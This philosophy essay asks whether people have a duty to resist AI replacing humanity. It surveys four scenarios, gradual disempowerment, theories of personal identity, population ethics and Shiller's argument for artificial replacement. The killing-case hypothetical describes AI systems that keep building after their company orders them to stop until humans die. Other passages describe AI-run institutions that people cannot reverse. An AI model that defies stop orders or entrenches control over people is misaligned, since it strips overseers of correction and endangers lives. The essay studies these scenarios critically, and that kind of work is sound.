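# Whether people have a moral duty to resist the replacement of humanity by artificial intelligence

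## What replacement by AI could mean, and what a duty to resist would be

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay presented at a NASA symposium in 1993, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted that people would soon build machines more intelligent than themselves, and that the human era would end shortly after. He said he would be surprised if such machines appeared before 2005 or after 2030. He reasoned that a machine more intelligent than its designers could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one, at a pace people could not follow. He called this event the Singularity, a point past which existing ways of predicting the future stop working.

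If Vinge was roughly right, people face not only a technical question but also the moral question of whether they have a duty to stop AI from replacing humanity, or at least to influence how it does so. Replacement here means that AI systems either exist instead of humans or take over from them in deciding how the world goes. People could lose control of the world and still live on in it.

Some people, usually called successionists, believe it would be good for AI to succeed humanity, or at least that nobody should prevent it. The essayist Ginevra Lily Davis describes humans as an intermediary step on the way to machines, and Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, calls her essay the best account of the successionist impulse. According to Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Dan Faggella goes further and argues that people have a moral duty to create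 a superior species and then step aside. Elon Musk's position is less clear. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reproduces a post in which Musk called spreading superintelligence to the stars a success for a "biological bootloader" (a bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system). Many readers took this as an endorsement of replacement, although the post does not say that humans should disappear.

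Teslo, who had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks when she wrote, does not think outright successionism is common there. She far more often met a milder view, which its critics call handoverism, in which humanity survives but entrusts its future to a benevolent AI. Many people in the industry reject that too. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the AI researcher Jan Leike disavows it and that Boaz Barak, another AI researcher, wants humans to keep control over AI systems. Vinge was uneasy about his own forecast. He listed physical extinction among the possible outcomes and suspected that it might not be the most frightening one.

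### Four cases

People who argue about replacement often have different events in mind. Four cases cover most of them.

In the killing case, AI systems kill everyone against their will. Suppose a company puts a network of AI systems in charge of building data centres and power stations, and the network keeps building after the company orders it to stop. The new plants cover the farmland, and their waste ruins the air and water. Within a few years everyone is dead. The systems need not be malicious for this to happen. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, point out that humans need a narrow range of temperature, air pressure, oxygen and food, whereas engineers can already build machines that work under the ocean or on Mars. Most large changes to the planet would therefore kill people unless someone took great care to keep it habitable.

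In the sidelining case, humans survive, but AI systems run the economy, politics and culture, and humans cannot take back control. Some decades from now, a retired bus driver might live comfortably on a state payment while AI-run firms produce nearly everything. She votes, but AI systems draft the laws, and the ministers who sign them cannot understand them. One year a large majority votes to return the courts and the power grid to human control. The vote changes nothing, because no human knows how to run them any more and the AI systems keep running them.

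Critch and Krueger offer a test for when people "cannot take control back." They call an AI technology prepotent if it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and if no group of humans could stop or reverse the change, even if everyone in the group suddenly agreed to. The bus driver's world meets this test, but a world where people have delegated a great deal to AI systems and could still switch them off after a hard political fight does not.

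In the dying-out case, humans freely stop having children and leave the world to flourishing AI successors. Imagine that over two centuries people everywhere find other things to live for. Nobody forbids children or campaigns against them. The last few thousand people live long, healthy lives among AI companions whom they regard as heirs, and after the last person dies, the successors carry on with science, music and friendships. The choice would not be fully free if firms had built AI companions to displace human partners, or if people could no longer afford children in an economy run by AI systems. The story would then belong partly to the sidelining case.

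In the merging case, humans change themselves step by step until their descendants are largely machines. For example, a woman might get an implant that restores her memory after a stroke. Her son might replace a good part of his brain with faster components, and his daughter might never have a biological body. Nobody in the family dies along the way. Vinge thought the best outcome one could ask for was that humans become their own successors. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, similarly wrote in a 2017 blog post, quoted in Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, that people can either start up digital intelligence and then fade away or work out how to merge with it.

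In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) distinguishes this hope from successionism. Torres notes that many people who want to merge with machines, or to copy their minds into computers, strongly object to autonomous AI systems pushing humans aside. They want transformed humans to inherit the world, while successionists would leave it to beings that engineers built from scratch. Torres still expects both plans to end the biological species, because unmodified people would be useless to their successors and would use up resources. That conclusion also depends on how the successors would treat unmodified people, and Vinge hoped they would treat them kindly.

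### How humans could be sidelined without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could be sidelined without a plot by AI systems or a sudden jump in their abilities. This case may seem the hardest to believe, since people would presumably object long before the end. The paper gives two reasons why economies, states and cultures broadly serve people. One is deliberate control, which people exert by voting, going on strike and choosing what to buy. The less obvious reason is that these institutions need human labour and thinking to function, so they cannot neglect people too badly for too long.

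In the economy, for example, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the United States' gross domestic product, and about 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labour for over a century. People have money mainly because firms need their work, and firms sell things like coffee because people spend that money on them. If AI systems come to do nearly all work better and more cheaply, wages shrink, people spend less, and firms have less reason to provide what people want. A company that insists on close human oversight also loses business to competitors that do not.

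States also depend on people for taxes, and for officials and soldiers, who might refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by AI profits with today's rentier states, which live on oil or other rents and so have less need to listen to their citizens. With automated police and armies, a government would also have less to fear from protest. Culture has depended on people too, because ideas used to spread only through them, so an ideology that destroyed its believers tended to disappear with them. That limit weakens once AI systems can produce ideas and pass them on to each other.

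Kulveit and colleagues argue that the state would not solve the problem by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. Citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them, so they would need it to stay benevolent. Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people remain rich but lose their influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to get even food and energy because AI systems outbid them. The sidelining case covers both, and the second could end in extinction.

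The argument rests on historical parallels, and Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has ever seen a society that did not need its people. Rentier states are an imperfect guide because they still rely on human soldiers and clerks. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of this kind include only the feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out the opposition that people would organise once they saw what was happening. He argues that societies interpret new technologies, fight over them and sometimes change their course. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but they expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, which would make coordination harder. That is a reason to expect resistance to be difficult, but it does not show that there would be none. Jedlička's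 objection therefore makes the sidelining case less certain but does not rule it out.

People could also choose to be sidelined. Teslo reads the essayist Scott Alexander as favouring a plan in which people build a godlike AI, become convinced it is fully aligned with human interests, and then let it arrange the world as it sees fit. If they could never reverse that decision, they would still be sidelined, however pleasant the result.

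People can lose control without being replaced. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they observe that humans can lose this without any AI gaining it. If badly designed trading software wrecked the world's food supply, people would have lost control of something they care about a great deal, but nothing would have replaced them.

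### Who counts as "we"

Whether humanity has come to an end depends on who belongs to it. Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, notes that writers who warn of AI's danger to "us" rarely say whom they mean, and asks whether the word could include AI systems. The philosopher Toby Ord says that if people somehow give rise to new kinds of moral agents, his term "humanity" should include them.

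Sauchelli compares two theories of what people fundamentally are. According to animalism, each of us is a biological organism. Animalists could extend the theory to species that evolve from *Homo sapiens*, but not to an AI system running on computer chips. According to the psychological approach, each of us is a mind, and a person continues to exist as long as there is some continuity of memories, plans, character and consciousness. Its supporters appeal to imaginary brain transplants. If surgeons moved your brain into another body and your memories came with it, many people would say you now had a new body.

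On the psychological approach, whether an AI system could be one of us depends on whether minds like ours require living tissue. If they do, ordinary AI systems are not among us. If functionalism is correct, and a mind depends only on how its parts work together and not on what they are made of, then an AI system with the right mental life might be. Sauchelli doubts that any current system qualifies, and is not convinced that digital hardware could support the relevant kind of consciousness.

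Whether human emulations, which are working computer copies of particular people's minds, would count as survivors depends on the same dispute. Critch and Krueger raise the possibility that no biological humans remain while emulations continue to operate, and they decline to say whether humanity would then be extinct. An animalist has to say that it would, while a functionalist can say that it would not. A functionalist can also treat emulations differently from other AI systems, because an emulation of your sister would have her memories and unfinished plans, whereas an AI system built from scratch would not continue anyone's life.

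Who counts as "us" matters less in two of the four cases. The victims in the killing case are dead either way, and the bus driver has still lost her say over the courts that AI systems run. The question matters more in the merging case, which is extinction for an animalist but for a functionalist may be no more of an ending than growing up is. The dying-out case falls in between, because a broad enough "we" would make the AI successors something like a next generation.

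AI systems could have moral status even if they are not part of the "we". A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that others can wrong it. Sauchelli remarks that some animals deserve moral recognition without being part of humanity, and that the same may be true of some AI systems.

### What kind of duty

A duty to resist replacement is more than a reason to resist it. Suppose an employer asks an engineer to build a system that will take over a government ministry's work, and she fears that the project is a step towards the sidelining case.

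A reason is a consideration that counts in favour of doing something. Her fear is a reason to refuse, and the salary that pays for her father's care is a reason to accept. She is permitted to refuse if refusing would not be wrong, and she may also be permitted to accept.

A pro tanto duty has weight, but other moral considerations can outweigh it. If you promise to meet a friend but miss the meeting because you stop to help at a road accident, you do nothing wrong, but you owe your friend an explanation because the promise still counted. A duty all things considered is what a person must do given everything that bears on the choice, and failing to do it is wrong. Philosophers call acts that go beyond duty supererogatory. For example, the engineer might resign, give away her savings and campaign against such systems for ten years. Many people would admire her for it, but nobody could fairly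 blame her for doing less.

The claim that people should let AI take over also comes in stronger and weaker forms. Faggella, as Shapiro reports him, asserts a duty to step aside. A weaker view is that people are free to let AI successors replace them, but have no duty to. Even this view is incompatible with a duty to resist, because a duty to do something rules out permission not to do it. Anyone who defends an all-things-considered duty to resist therefore has to show that standing by would be wrong, and showing that people have no duty to step aside is not enough. A pro tanto duty is easier to defend because its supporters can concede that it gives way in some circumstances, such as when resisting would mean killing innocent people.

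A duty to resist would require people to prevent replacement or delay it. A treaty against building certain systems would count, even if it only delayed replacement by twenty years. Shaping replacement, by contrast, means influencing the terms on which it happens, for example through a law that guaranteed unmodified people land and income in the merging case. Vinge asked whether the Singularity could be avoided and, if not, whether people could guide events so as to survive. He believed that competition made prevention hopeless, but he thought people could still set the initial conditions, much as a small push can influence an avalanche.

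Shaping can remain possible after resistance has failed. Critch and Krueger say that once someone has deployed a prepotent AI technology, humanity can no longer stop its effects but might still channel them. The two aims can also conflict. A researcher who joins an AI company to make its systems kinder may help the company build them sooner, while someone who boycotts the industry gives up whatever influence she had inside it. A duty to shape would not automatically imply a duty to resist, and the four cases may call for different responses. In the killing case it is hard to see what terms could be acceptable, but in the merging case the terms may be most of what matters.

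Finally, it matters whether the duty belongs to each person, so that you or the engineer could fulfil or violate it alone, or to humanity together, so that only many people acting in concert could fulfil it. Critch and Krueger describe a case in which one group runs a powerful AI system that lacks some key ability, and another group publishes an algorithm that happens to supply it. The system learns the algorithm and becomes unstoppable. One could argue that neither group was solely responsible for the result, although the two could have prevented it by coordinating. They also mention a form of extinction that humanity fails to prevent even though it could do so at every point along the way. An individual can hardly have a duty to stop single-handedly what only billions of people, or their governments, could stop, but she might still have a duty to do her share, or to help bring the others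 together.

### How near such AI might be

Estimates of how soon this could matter vary widely. In November 2026 Teslo reported that many circles in San Francisco expected AI systems to start improving themselves, with each generation building the next, in perhaps a few months, and that some people expected it sooner. This is hearsay, and Teslo herself warns that being close to a technology does not make people much better at predicting its impact. Jedlička, writing in August 2026, offers no date, but he considers it highly unlikely that progress will continue unhindered, because political conflict and organised opposition could divert or even reverse it. Experts also disagreed widely before the current systems existed. Critch and Krueger cite a 2016 survey that asked machine-learning researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. On average,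 they gave a 10% chance of such machines within nine years and a 50% chance within 45 years, or by around 2061. Researchers from Asia expected them in 30 years and North Americans in 74.

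## What would be lost or done wrong if humanity were replaced

People can have a duty to resist replacement only if it would destroy something worth protecting or wrong someone. In the killing case it clearly would, since billions of people would die. The dying-out case is harder, because everyone lives a full life and the last people are content to leave the world to their AI companions. Philosophers disagree about whether anything bad happens in this case.

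### Going Extinct and Being Extinct

*If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) sorts the possible positions by separating two meanings of extinction. Going Extinct is the process by which humanity ends, which could be a week of mass death or two centuries of falling birth rates. Being Extinct is the state that follows, in which there are no humans. Torres compares this to the difference between dying and being dead. One person might fear a painful death but not mind no longer existing, while another might dread no longer existing even if she knew she would die peacefully in her sleep.

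Nearly everyone accepts what Torres calls the consensus view, that human extinction would be bad at least to the extent that it made people suffer or cut their lives short against their will. On an equivalence view, nothing else about extinction is bad. A catastrophe that killed everyone would be worse than other catastrophes only because it harmed more people, and extinction would not be bad if it harmed nobody and happened because enough people chose not to have children. On a further-loss view, the absence of humans is itself bad, so extinction can be terrible even if the process of going extinct harms nobody. Pro-extinctionists think the absence of humans would be better than their continued existence.

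The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a catastrophe that kills 99% of humanity, and a catastrophe that kills everyone. He thought the difference between 99% and 100% was much greater than the difference between peace and 99%, because the last deaths would also end humanity's future. An equivalence theorist thinks the last 1% of deaths is as bad as any other 1%, and that the empty world afterwards makes the catastrophe no worse. A pro-extinctionist would usually agree that each death makes the catastrophe worse, but would think the world is better once nobody is left.

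The best-known argument for human extinction comes from the philosopher David Benatar. He holds that a life contains pain, which is bad, and pleasure, which is good, whereas never existing is good because it involves no pain and not bad because nobody misses the pleasure. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, points out that if Benatar is right and people ought to choose the better outcome, they would be obliged to choose extinction even if future people would have been happy and harmed no one.

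Benatar still rejects killing as a way to bring about extinction, and so do nearly all pro-extinctionists. Torres names the Gaia Liberation Front, which urged people to release engineered pathogens, as an exception. Most pro-extinctionists could therefore help resist a replacement that involved killing people. They would welcome the end of humanity if people died out instead, although Benatar's argument seems to count just as much against creating AI successors that can feel pain.

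### If only harm to people matters

The philosopher Jan Narveson defended an early equivalence view in 1967. He was a person-affecting utilitarian, meaning he thought an outcome could be worse only if it was worse for somebody. If a couple decides not to have a child, no child is worse off. Narveson saw nothing bad in everyone making that decision, even if humanity died out as a result, and he concluded that people have no obligation to keep humanity going.

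Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, credits Narveson with first discussing what philosophers now call the Procreation Asymmetry. This is the view that we have a strong reason not to have a child who would foreseeably have a miserable life, but that the fact that a child would have a happy life is not by itself a reason to have her.

Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, reaches a similar conclusion from contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that permits it. Objections must come from individuals and concern how the principle would affect them, so nobody can reject a principle on the ground that the universe would contain less beauty or happiness.

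In the killing case, the company might appeal to a principle that lets firms run any profitable AI system, however dangerous. Each victim could object that she would lose her life under this principle. The owners could object to a stricter principle only because it would cost them money, so the victims' objection is far stronger.

Finneron-Burns considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from coming into existence, end rational life and civilization, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them. She argues that contractualists can accept only the last two as reasons. The trauma could be severe. Torres observes that people in a disaster often comfort each other by saying that it is not the end of the world, which would be false in this case.

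In the dying-out case, the relevant principle permits people to remain childless even if everyone does so. The people alive at the time can hardly reject it, since they are doing what they want. A few might grieve for humanity, but forcing unwilling people to have children would burden those people much more. *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (Beard and Kaczmarek, 2019) quotes Finneron-Burns's argument that nobody can wrong the children who never come into existence. Wronging a person means failing to take her interests into account, and someone who never exists has no interests and bears no burdens. This argument doesn't depend on AI successors, so it would permit humanity to die out even if it left behind an empty planet.

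It matters that people choose freely. Torres imagines an AI system that convinces everyone that birth is always a harm, so that humanity disappears over about 120 years. Equivalence theorists would presumably have no objection if the system used good arguments and coerced nobody, but they would object if it tricked people who wanted children.

Beard and Kaczmarek object that people have an interest in receiving benefits as well as in avoiding burdens. They follow Parfit in holding that existing can be good for a person without being better for her than never existing. A happy daughter can be glad that her parents had her. If they had decided not to, they would have passed over an outcome that was good for her. Beard and Kaczmarek think this could give her a claim, though perhaps a weaker one than the claims of people who would exist regardless. They add that creating a child with a terrible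 life would presumably wrong that child, so the effects of coming into existence can matter morally.

Finneron-Burns could answer that the miserable child will suffer if her parents conceive her, whereas the happy child, if never conceived, will not exist to miss anything. Beard and Kaczmarek concede that their arguments cannot force a contractualist to change her mind. But if they are right, possible AI successors with good lives might have claims too, so their argument does not clearly favour keeping humanity going.

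A more serious problem is that every large future population will include some miserable people. If their misery makes the world worse and everyone else's happiness does not make it better, then a future generation makes the world worse even if almost all of its members are happy. Parfit called this the absurd conclusion, and Beard and Kaczmarek raise it against the view that adding happy people is neutral. On that view, human extinction would be an improvement, which is close to pro-extinctionism. An equivalence theorist can avoid this by holding that happy lives offset miserable ones but give no reason to have children. She then has to explain why happiness counts in the first case but not the second.

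Everyday decisions give the neutral view some support. When a government considers making a road safer, it counts the people it would save and ignores the happiness of their descendants. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that officials may do this only because they know so little about how the descendants' lives would go.

Equivalence views concern extinction, but the theories behind them also apply to the sidelining case, where nobody goes extinct. Narveson would care whether people were worse off, and the retired bus driver lives comfortably. A contractualist could also consider her objection that she and her neighbours have permanently lost the power to change how their society works. People who grow up in that world could object too, because they will exist. In the merging case, neither theory gives much reason to object as long as people change themselves willingly and do not harm those who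 refuse.

An equivalence view can therefore support a strong duty to resist in the killing case. Torres, who accepts such a view with some qualifications, doubts that AI is likely to kill everyone, but argues that so much suffering and death would be reason enough to do everything possible to prevent it. Equivalence theorists who follow the ancient philosopher Epicurus would struggle to say what was bad about an AI system killing everyone instantly, painlessly and without warning, because they deny that death harms the person who dies.

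### Sidgwick and Parfit on the lost future

Many people think that extinction would involve a loss beyond the deaths themselves. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, notes that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and before their time. The difference seems to be that other people will outlive them.

In three of the four cases, however, humanity may leave successors. An article in Salon (2023) calls the disappearance of *Homo sapiens* terminal extinction, and calls it final extinction if our species also leaves no successor. A further-loss view supports a duty to resist replacement only if terminal extinction is bad enough by itself. The loss must remain even if the AI successors are happy, carry on human projects and can act morally.

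The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick saw nothing obviously wrong with one person's celibacy, but he called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes." His reasoning fits what philosophers now call the Total View, on which one outcome is better than another if and only if it contains more total value. For utilitarians this value is well-being, and early extinction is bad because it prevents so many good lives. The astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that 500 trillion more people could live on Earth if humanity lasted another 10 million years, assuming a constant population and 100-year lifespans. Torres also cites an estimate that at least 10^58 people could exist across the universe if future civilisations run digital people on enormous computers.

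Most of this loss disappears if the AI successors are happy. A total utilitarian does not care whether the happiness belongs to humans, and the 10^58 people in the larger estimate are already digital. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" to include any descendants with at least comparable moral status, even if they are not biological. Torres points out that, under this definition, an AI system that counted as our descendant and had that status could kill every member of our species without causing "human extinction." The event would still be a horrible catastrophe, but it would be more like a genocide than an extinction.

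A total utilitarian may even have to favour replacement. If AI successors would be happier than people, or if the same resources could support many more of them, they would make the world better. The philosopher Derek Shiller concludes from a similar premise that people should engineer their own extinction. In principle this reasoning extends to the killing case, because eight billion deaths are few compared with 10^58 good lives. Other things being equal, a total utilitarian would still prefer successors who spared the people already alive. They would also have no reason to welcome AI systems that feel nothing, since these would add no happiness.

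Many philosophers reject the Total View because it implies what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. On the Total View, a huge population whose lives are barely worth living can be better than a smaller population with excellent lives, because it can contain more total well-being. By the same reasoning, a vast number of barely contented AI minds could be better than a flourishing humanity.

Parfit also described people who see little value in the mere sum of happiness and care about what Sidgwick called ideal goods, such as science, art and progress towards a just world. They think extinction would be so bad because it would prevent the highest achievements, which are still to come. If AI successors made those achievements, most of this loss would be avoided too.

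People who hold this view would not be satisfied by the survival of our species alone. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, describes a virus that takes away everyone's ability to reason, and adds that dependence on technology might have the same effect. Humans would survive without science or art, so someone who valued only ideal goods should find this no better than extinction. In the sidelining case, people might gradually lose such abilities through lack of practice. But someone who did not mind who produced science and art would have little to regret as long as AI systems kept producing them.

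### Scheffler on projects that need a future

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler starts from what people alive today care about. In his book *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), "afterlife" means the lives that other people lead after one's own death. A linguist might spend her career recording a dying language for a dictionary that scholars will use for centuries. If she learned that nobody would ever have another child, she might see little point in finishing it, even though she could expect a long and healthy life. According to Torres, Scheffler thinks many people who knew that extinction was imminent would become despondent and detached from much of what gives their lives value.

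This is a harm to living people, so Narveson and Finneron-Burns could count it as well. Scheffler goes further than they do, arguing that valuing something involves wanting it to last. People who value singing, friendship and family celebrations want these to continue after they are gone, and extinction would end all of them. According to Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, Scheffler later argued that the value of humanity itself also gives people reasons to extend the chain of human generations, independent of their personal attachments.

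How much AI successors would reduce the loss depends on what a person values. AI scholars could use the linguist's dictionary. The philosopher Günther Anders feared that extinction would be a second death for everyone who had ever lived, because nobody would be left to remember them. Successors who kept good archives could prevent that. But a farmer who improves his land for his great-grandchildren would still lose what he worked for, because the harvest would go to someone else's heirs. Singing and joking are harder to classify. AI successors might do both, but a man who loves his family's New Year party may not care whether other beings hold parties.

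In the dying-out case, the last people regard their AI companions as heirs, so they would presumably not despair, and Scheffler's claim about despondency hardly applies. His reasons for extending the chain of generations still apply, because the chain ends even if the last people are content.

Fanciullo also describes Kaczmarek and Beard's argument that earlier generations made grave sacrifices for the future of our species, and that those sacrifices will be worthwhile only if future generations exist and have lives worth living. Whether AI successors could make them worthwhile depends on what people made the sacrifices for. A scientist who gave up her health for the progress of knowledge might be satisfied with AI successors, but a mother who went hungry so that her children could eat was probably thinking of her descendants.

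### Frick on the value of humanity itself

Frick proposes that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake. Fanciullo explains that Frick puts humanity in the same category as natural wonders, great works of art and cultures, and thinks that responding properly to their value includes being disposed to ensure that they survive. Frick rejects the idea that people should preserve humanity in order to add happy lives to the world. If that were the reason, it would not matter whether many trillions of people lived all at once and then died out, or the same number lived one generation after another over a much longer time.

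Cherishing something does not commit anyone to making more of it. Finneron-Burns gives the example of the Great Sphinx of Giza, which people can want to preserve without wanting more Sphinxes. But she adds that humans die, so humanity is more like a forest, which lasts only if new trees replace the old ones. Preserving humanity therefore requires some people to have children, and in the dying-out case, humanity's final value would count against everyone's free choice not to. Frick takes no position on how strong the reasons to preserve humanity are or exactly what they require, so his argument supports at most a pro tanto duty whose strength nobody has specified.

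Frick's view allows two readings when humanity's successors are AI systems. He says that humanity is special because of its capacities for language, rational thought, morality, art and a sense of history. If those capacities are what matters, AI systems that had them could preserve humanity's value. His comparison with works of art suggests they could not. If an earthquake destroyed the Sphinx and a sculptor put up a finer statue, the world would still have lost the Sphinx. Someone who cherishes humanity could likewise regret its disappearance even if its successors were happier and wiser. The second reading fits better with Frick's emphasis on preserving a valuable thing rather than producing more value, and it gives him a reason to oppose replacement that a total utilitarian lacks.

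The merging case is less clear, because Frick does not define the survival of humanity. Finneron-Burns describes Frick's example of a world in which each generation starts from scratch and knows nothing of the one before. The species survives, but Frick thinks much of what we mean by humanity does not. If memory and culture matter that much, gradual change might preserve what he values, much as Latin lives on in Italian and French although nobody grows up speaking it. In the sidelining case, the species and its culture survive, but Frick wants humanity to flourish, not just carry on grimly. A comfortable people with no influence over their future may not be flourishing.

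Finneron-Burns defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. On her definition, humanity would end if AI systems replaced people, even if those systems could do everything humans can. She admits that anyone who includes bodies in the definition has to explain why bodies matter, and suggests that they may matter to us because we feel kinship with our own kind, which is a form of loyalty to one's species. Her definition is compatible with her contractualism, since humanity could end in the dying-out case without anyone having acted wrongly.

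Fanciullo objects that nobody can say how much humanity's final value is worth. Almost everyone would prefer extinction to an endless future of misery, so that value cannot outweigh everything. Fanciullo imagines a future in which half of all lives are barely worth living and the other half barely not worth living, so that the good and bad balance exactly. If making one of the good lives slightly bad would make extinction better, humanity's final value makes almost no difference. If survival would still be better, more lives could be made slightly bad, one by one, until extinction became better. Fanciullo argues that any particular turning point would be arbitrary, and that the reasons to prevent extinction therefore come only from the welfare of future lives.

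Ordinary promises share this problem with Frick's view. A man who has promised to help his sister move house cannot say exactly how bad a cold would excuse him, but his promise still counts. Fanciullo's alternative gives exact answers, but if it covers AI welfare too, it leads back to the conclusion that sufficiently happy successors would make up for the loss of humanity.

### Jonas on keeping morality in the world

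In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that people have a duty not to destroy the future possibility of human life. His reason, according to Torres, was that humans are the only known creatures free enough to take moral responsibility for their actions. If humans disappeared, morality would disappear from the physical world, because no one would be left who could act rightly or wrongly.

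The imperative concerns the effects of a person's own actions, so it applies most clearly to the engineers who build a dangerous system and the investors who pay for it. A bus driver who has nothing to do with the system does not obviously violate the imperative by failing to stop them, so a general duty to resist would need a further argument.

If AI successors could act morally, Jonas's reason for preserving humanity would lose much of its force, since morality would still exist in the world. But the successors would have to choose freely and take responsibility for their choices. A lift that never traps anyone does what its designers wanted, but it doesn't act morally. People might not be able to tell whether AI systems met this requirement, and after humanity had died out there would be no way to correct a mistake. Someone who accepts Jonas's reasoning therefore has grounds to oppose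 the dying-out case until she is confident that the successors would meet it.

In the sidelining case, people remain capable of moral responsibility but have fewer chances to exercise it. The bus driver can still look after a sick neighbour, but she no longer shares responsibility for the courts. This outcome violates Jonas's imperative only if the human life he wanted to protect includes responsibility for society as a whole.

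### The views applied to the four cases

The table covers the case where the AI successors are happy, carry on human projects and can act morally. Most of these philosophers were not writing about AI, so many of the entries are inferences from their arguments.

| View | Killing case | Dying-out case | Sidelining case | Merging case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narveson | Wrong | Permissible | Bad only if people are worse off | Permissible if nobody is worse off |
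| Finneron-Burns (contractualism) | Wrong | Permissible | Wrong if people can reasonably reject their loss of control | Permissible if people choose freely |
| Sidgwick (total utilitarianism) | Very bad for the victims, but enough happy successors could outweigh this | Better, if the successors add enough happiness | Depends on total happiness | Better, if it increases total happiness |
| Scheffler | Bad | A loss, because the chain of human generations ends | Bad if people's projects lose their point | Little loss if people still see the future as theirs |
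| Frick | Bad, with a loss beyond the deaths | Probably a loss | A loss if humanity stops flourishing | Depends on how much continuity matters |
| Jonas | Wrong as killing, although morality survives | Little loss | Depends on how much responsibility people keep | Little loss |
| Benatar (pro-extinctionism) | Wrong | Good that humans die out, but bad to create successors that suffer | Bad, because people keep having children | Bad if the descendants suffer |

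## The argument that people should let better successors take over

A total utilitarian may have to welcome happy AI successors, but most people are not total utilitarians and can reject that conclusion along with the theory. *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (Shiller, 2017) argues for the same conclusion from a belief most people already hold, that it is wrong to ruin the lives of future generations for a small gain for ourselves. If the argument succeeds, people have no all-things-considered duty to resist at least one kind of replacement, and their wish to resist it may be selfish.

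### From future generations to AI successors

Shiller assumes that people will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally. Such minds could feel joy, fall in love, write novels and admire a mathematical theorem. He reasons, roughly, that engineers can already imitate some of what neurons do and are getting better at it. He admits that many people will doubt whether artificial minds could be conscious, and he does not try to settle the question.

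He also assumes that it will be comparatively easy to leave out human flaws. Evolution favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not those traits made them happy. As people age, their joints ache and their minds slow, and then they die. They want things they cannot have, act against their own interests and treat outsiders cruelly. Engineers designing a successor from scratch would not have to copy these flaws.

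Shiller then defends two moral principles. The Future Nonmaleficence Principle forbids us to improve our own well-being if doing so would harm future generations far more than it would benefit us. Under the Future Beneficence Principle, we should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when we can do so with comparatively little sacrifice. Both principles apply even if our choice changes who will exist.

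That condition is there because of what philosophers call the non-identity problem. Suppose a government keeps burning coal for another fifty years. Its policy affects where people live, whom they meet and when they conceive children, so the people alive a century later are not the same people who would have lived under a cleaner policy. Most people still think the policy is wrong, even though a woman whose town floods in 2130 cannot complain that it made her worse off, because without it she would never have been born.

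Someone might accept the first principle and reject the second because harming people is worse than failing to help them. Shiller replies that this distinction makes little sense here. If I break your leg, I lower your well-being, and if I decline to pay for your treatment, I only fail to raise it. But when our choice determines who will exist, no particular person's well-being goes up or down. We are choosing between groups of people with different levels of well-being. A ban on lowering well-being can then only mean a ban on choosing the group with the lower level, which amounts to a requirement to choose the group with the higher one.

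He adds that nearly every policy with long-term effects will harm some future people. A new railway might bring prosperity to millions and kill a few hundred in accidents. If only the harms counted, building it would be wrong, so benefits to future people must count too.

Shiller's principle resembles philosopher Julian Savulescu's Principle of Procreative Beneficence, which holds that prospective parents should select, from the children they could have, the one they expect to have the best life. On this view, if a couple undergoing fertility treatment has two embryos and one carries a gene for a painful disease, they should choose the other. Shiller extends this to a choice between biological and artificial children, and considers it morally irrelevant that artificial children would be made of silicon. He goes beyond Savulescu's principle because he also wants to count every later generation.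 If artificial creatures could build a lasting utopia, the benefits would keep accumulating.

The full argument can be set out in six steps:

1. People will be able to create artificial minds that are like natural minds in every morally relevant way.
2. They will be able to leave out human flaws, so these minds could have much better lives than humans do.
3. The land, energy and materials that keep humans alive would do more good if they went to such minds.
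4. Humanity could give way to them without much cost to the people alive at the time.
5. We should greatly improve the well-being of future generations if this costs us comparatively little, even if it changes who will exist.
6. Therefore, once such minds are possible, we should engineer our own extinction and devote our resources to creating and sustaining them.

Shiller calls the conclusion the Artificial Replacement Thesis. He finds it about as plausible that people should also end all animal life on Earth, because wild animals suffer so much.

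### The limits of the thesis

Shiller rules out forcing replacement on living people, and he does not ask anyone to commit suicide. Instead, artificial creatures could take the place of the next human generation, or each human generation could be much smaller than the one before. The last humans would not have to be lonely, since they would have each other and their artificial offspring.

He also leaves open whether people have an obligation to do this. Those who refuse may be doing nothing wrong, and he does not want to stop anyone from having natural children. He concludes only that replacing ourselves would be the "good and decent thing" for our species to do.

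The thesis therefore supports only the case in which humanity dies out. It rules out killing people, and it gives no reason to welcome a future in which humans are sidelined but go on using land and energy. Merging with AI would at least improve people's lives, but Shiller considers it the harder way to do so.

Even the dying-out case would be hard to bring about within these limits, because humanity would die out only if practically everyone agreed to stop having children. If only one person in a thousand wanted to keep having them, that would still be eight million people today. If their numbers doubled every generation, there would be eight billion of them after ten generations.

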